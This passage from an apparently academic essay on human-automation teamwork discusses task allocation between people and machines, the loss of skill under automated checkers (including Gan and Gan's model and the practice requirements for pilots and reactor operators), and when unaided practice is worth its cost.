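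Dekker and Woods (2002) object to the idea of dividing tasks between people and machines. Their paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, takes its name from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which go back to one that Paul Fitts published in 1951. Using such a list assumes that a designer can give one part of a job to a machine without affecting the rest. Dekker and Woods argue that machines can't simply replace people in this way, because the work itself changes. For example, once the computer was eliminating boxes for the students who queued them, the students had the new job of keeping the queue filled, which drew their attention away from the screen.

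Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also wrote that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely replace it. They disagree with Dekker and Woods about how well a designer can foresee those changes by dividing work into stages. If Dekker and Woods are right, an experimenter who reassigns tasks between people and machines also changes the tasks themselves. She can then show that a new arrangement works better than the old one, but not that allocation alone was responsible. This limit hardly matters to an employer choosing between the two arrangements.

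Task allocation does matter for proposals to turn workers into checkers. Margondai and colleagues argue that as AI overtakes experts on well-defined tasks, people should move towards specifying the work, verifying it and overseeing the systems that do it. They concede that this shift appears in experiments but barely in labour-market data. A person who only verifies has the job that Bainbridge considered impossible, especially if they never properly learned to do the work, as was the case for many of the developers who had an AI assistant.

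Fitts suggested having machines monitor people instead of having people monitor machines. A spelling checker works roughly this way, since the writer does the writing and the checker points out possible mistakes. The writer still gets most of the practice, though she may rely on the checker too much. Think-first designs use a version of the same idea.

Poor task allocation explains a good part of the failure to check and to stay engaged, because changing who did what reduced these problems within minutes, with the same automation. It doesn't explain all of it, since even people who had committed to an answer sometimes abandoned it for wrong advice. It explains lost practice less well. A designer can choose which practice people lose and replace some of it with training, but that training takes up part of the time the aid saved.

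### When an unaided skill is worth its cost

Whether people should keep practising a skill depends on how often they will need it and how much damage they would do without it. Gan and Gan built an economic model of an organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors and decides how much its staff should practise. Staff expertise helps even while the checker works, but a better checker makes it less useful and so gives the organisation less reason to pay for practice. These results come from an illustration with assumed values.

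| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops routine practice altogether, which need not be a mistake. If we count only the errors caught and assume that staff never improve during a failure, the best checker comes out ahead as long as it is out of action less than about 19% of the time. In the model, staff do improve during a failure, and after ten periods the gap between the two organisations has narrowed to 6 points.

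An average is the wrong standard if a single missed error could destroy a reactor, so Gan and Gan also calculate the cost of setting a minimum, such as catching at least half of all errors during any failure. This minimum adds about 15% to the total cost of the organisation with the best checker. It adds nothing with either of the two less informative checkers in the model, because the staff already practise enough to meet it.

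Retraining people after the checker fails doesn't help with errors that occur before the training takes effect. If training takes four periods to work and people lose 10% of their skill in each period, an organisation needs to start with about 37% more skill than its minimum. An emergency measure that needs no extra practice is to have people flag anything slightly suspicious. In the model, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors caught at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, although someone then has to deal with the false alarms.

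Some industries already require practice. In the United States, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a yearly test and practise specified emergencies. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

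Requiring a minimum number of landings doesn't guarantee flying skill. The long-haul pilots whom Haslbeck and Hoermann tested had averaged about three landings in the past month alone, yet they flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Such a minimum also doesn't help a pilot who has forgotten how to navigate with a paper chart. Gan and Gan report that US government auditors found in 2016 that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

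Whether doctors practise on patients or on recorded examinations matters as much as how much they practise. Suppose that the fall in detection at the Polish clinics was real, that AI caused it, and that regular unaided work could prevent it, although this last assumption is doubtful because the Polish doctors had kept up such work. A clinic whose AI was down for 200 examinations a year would then find adenomas in about 12 more patients by keeping its doctors in practice. But if the doctors practised on 500 patients a year without AI, and AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, they would find adenomas in about 40 fewer patients than with it, so the practice would do more harm than the outages. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this harm, provided that it prepares doctors for real patients.

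An unaided skill is most worth keeping when the aid can fail without warning, people would have no time to retrain, a mistake would be serious, and people can practise the skill safely. Hand-flying meets all these conditions, since pilots can practise it in a simulator. A skill can also be worth keeping if people need it to notice the aid's errors while the aid is working. The pilots Volz interviewed about flight planning valued estimation for this reason. An airline could therefore reasonably let its pilots forget how to use the slide rule, but not how to estimate the fuel they need.
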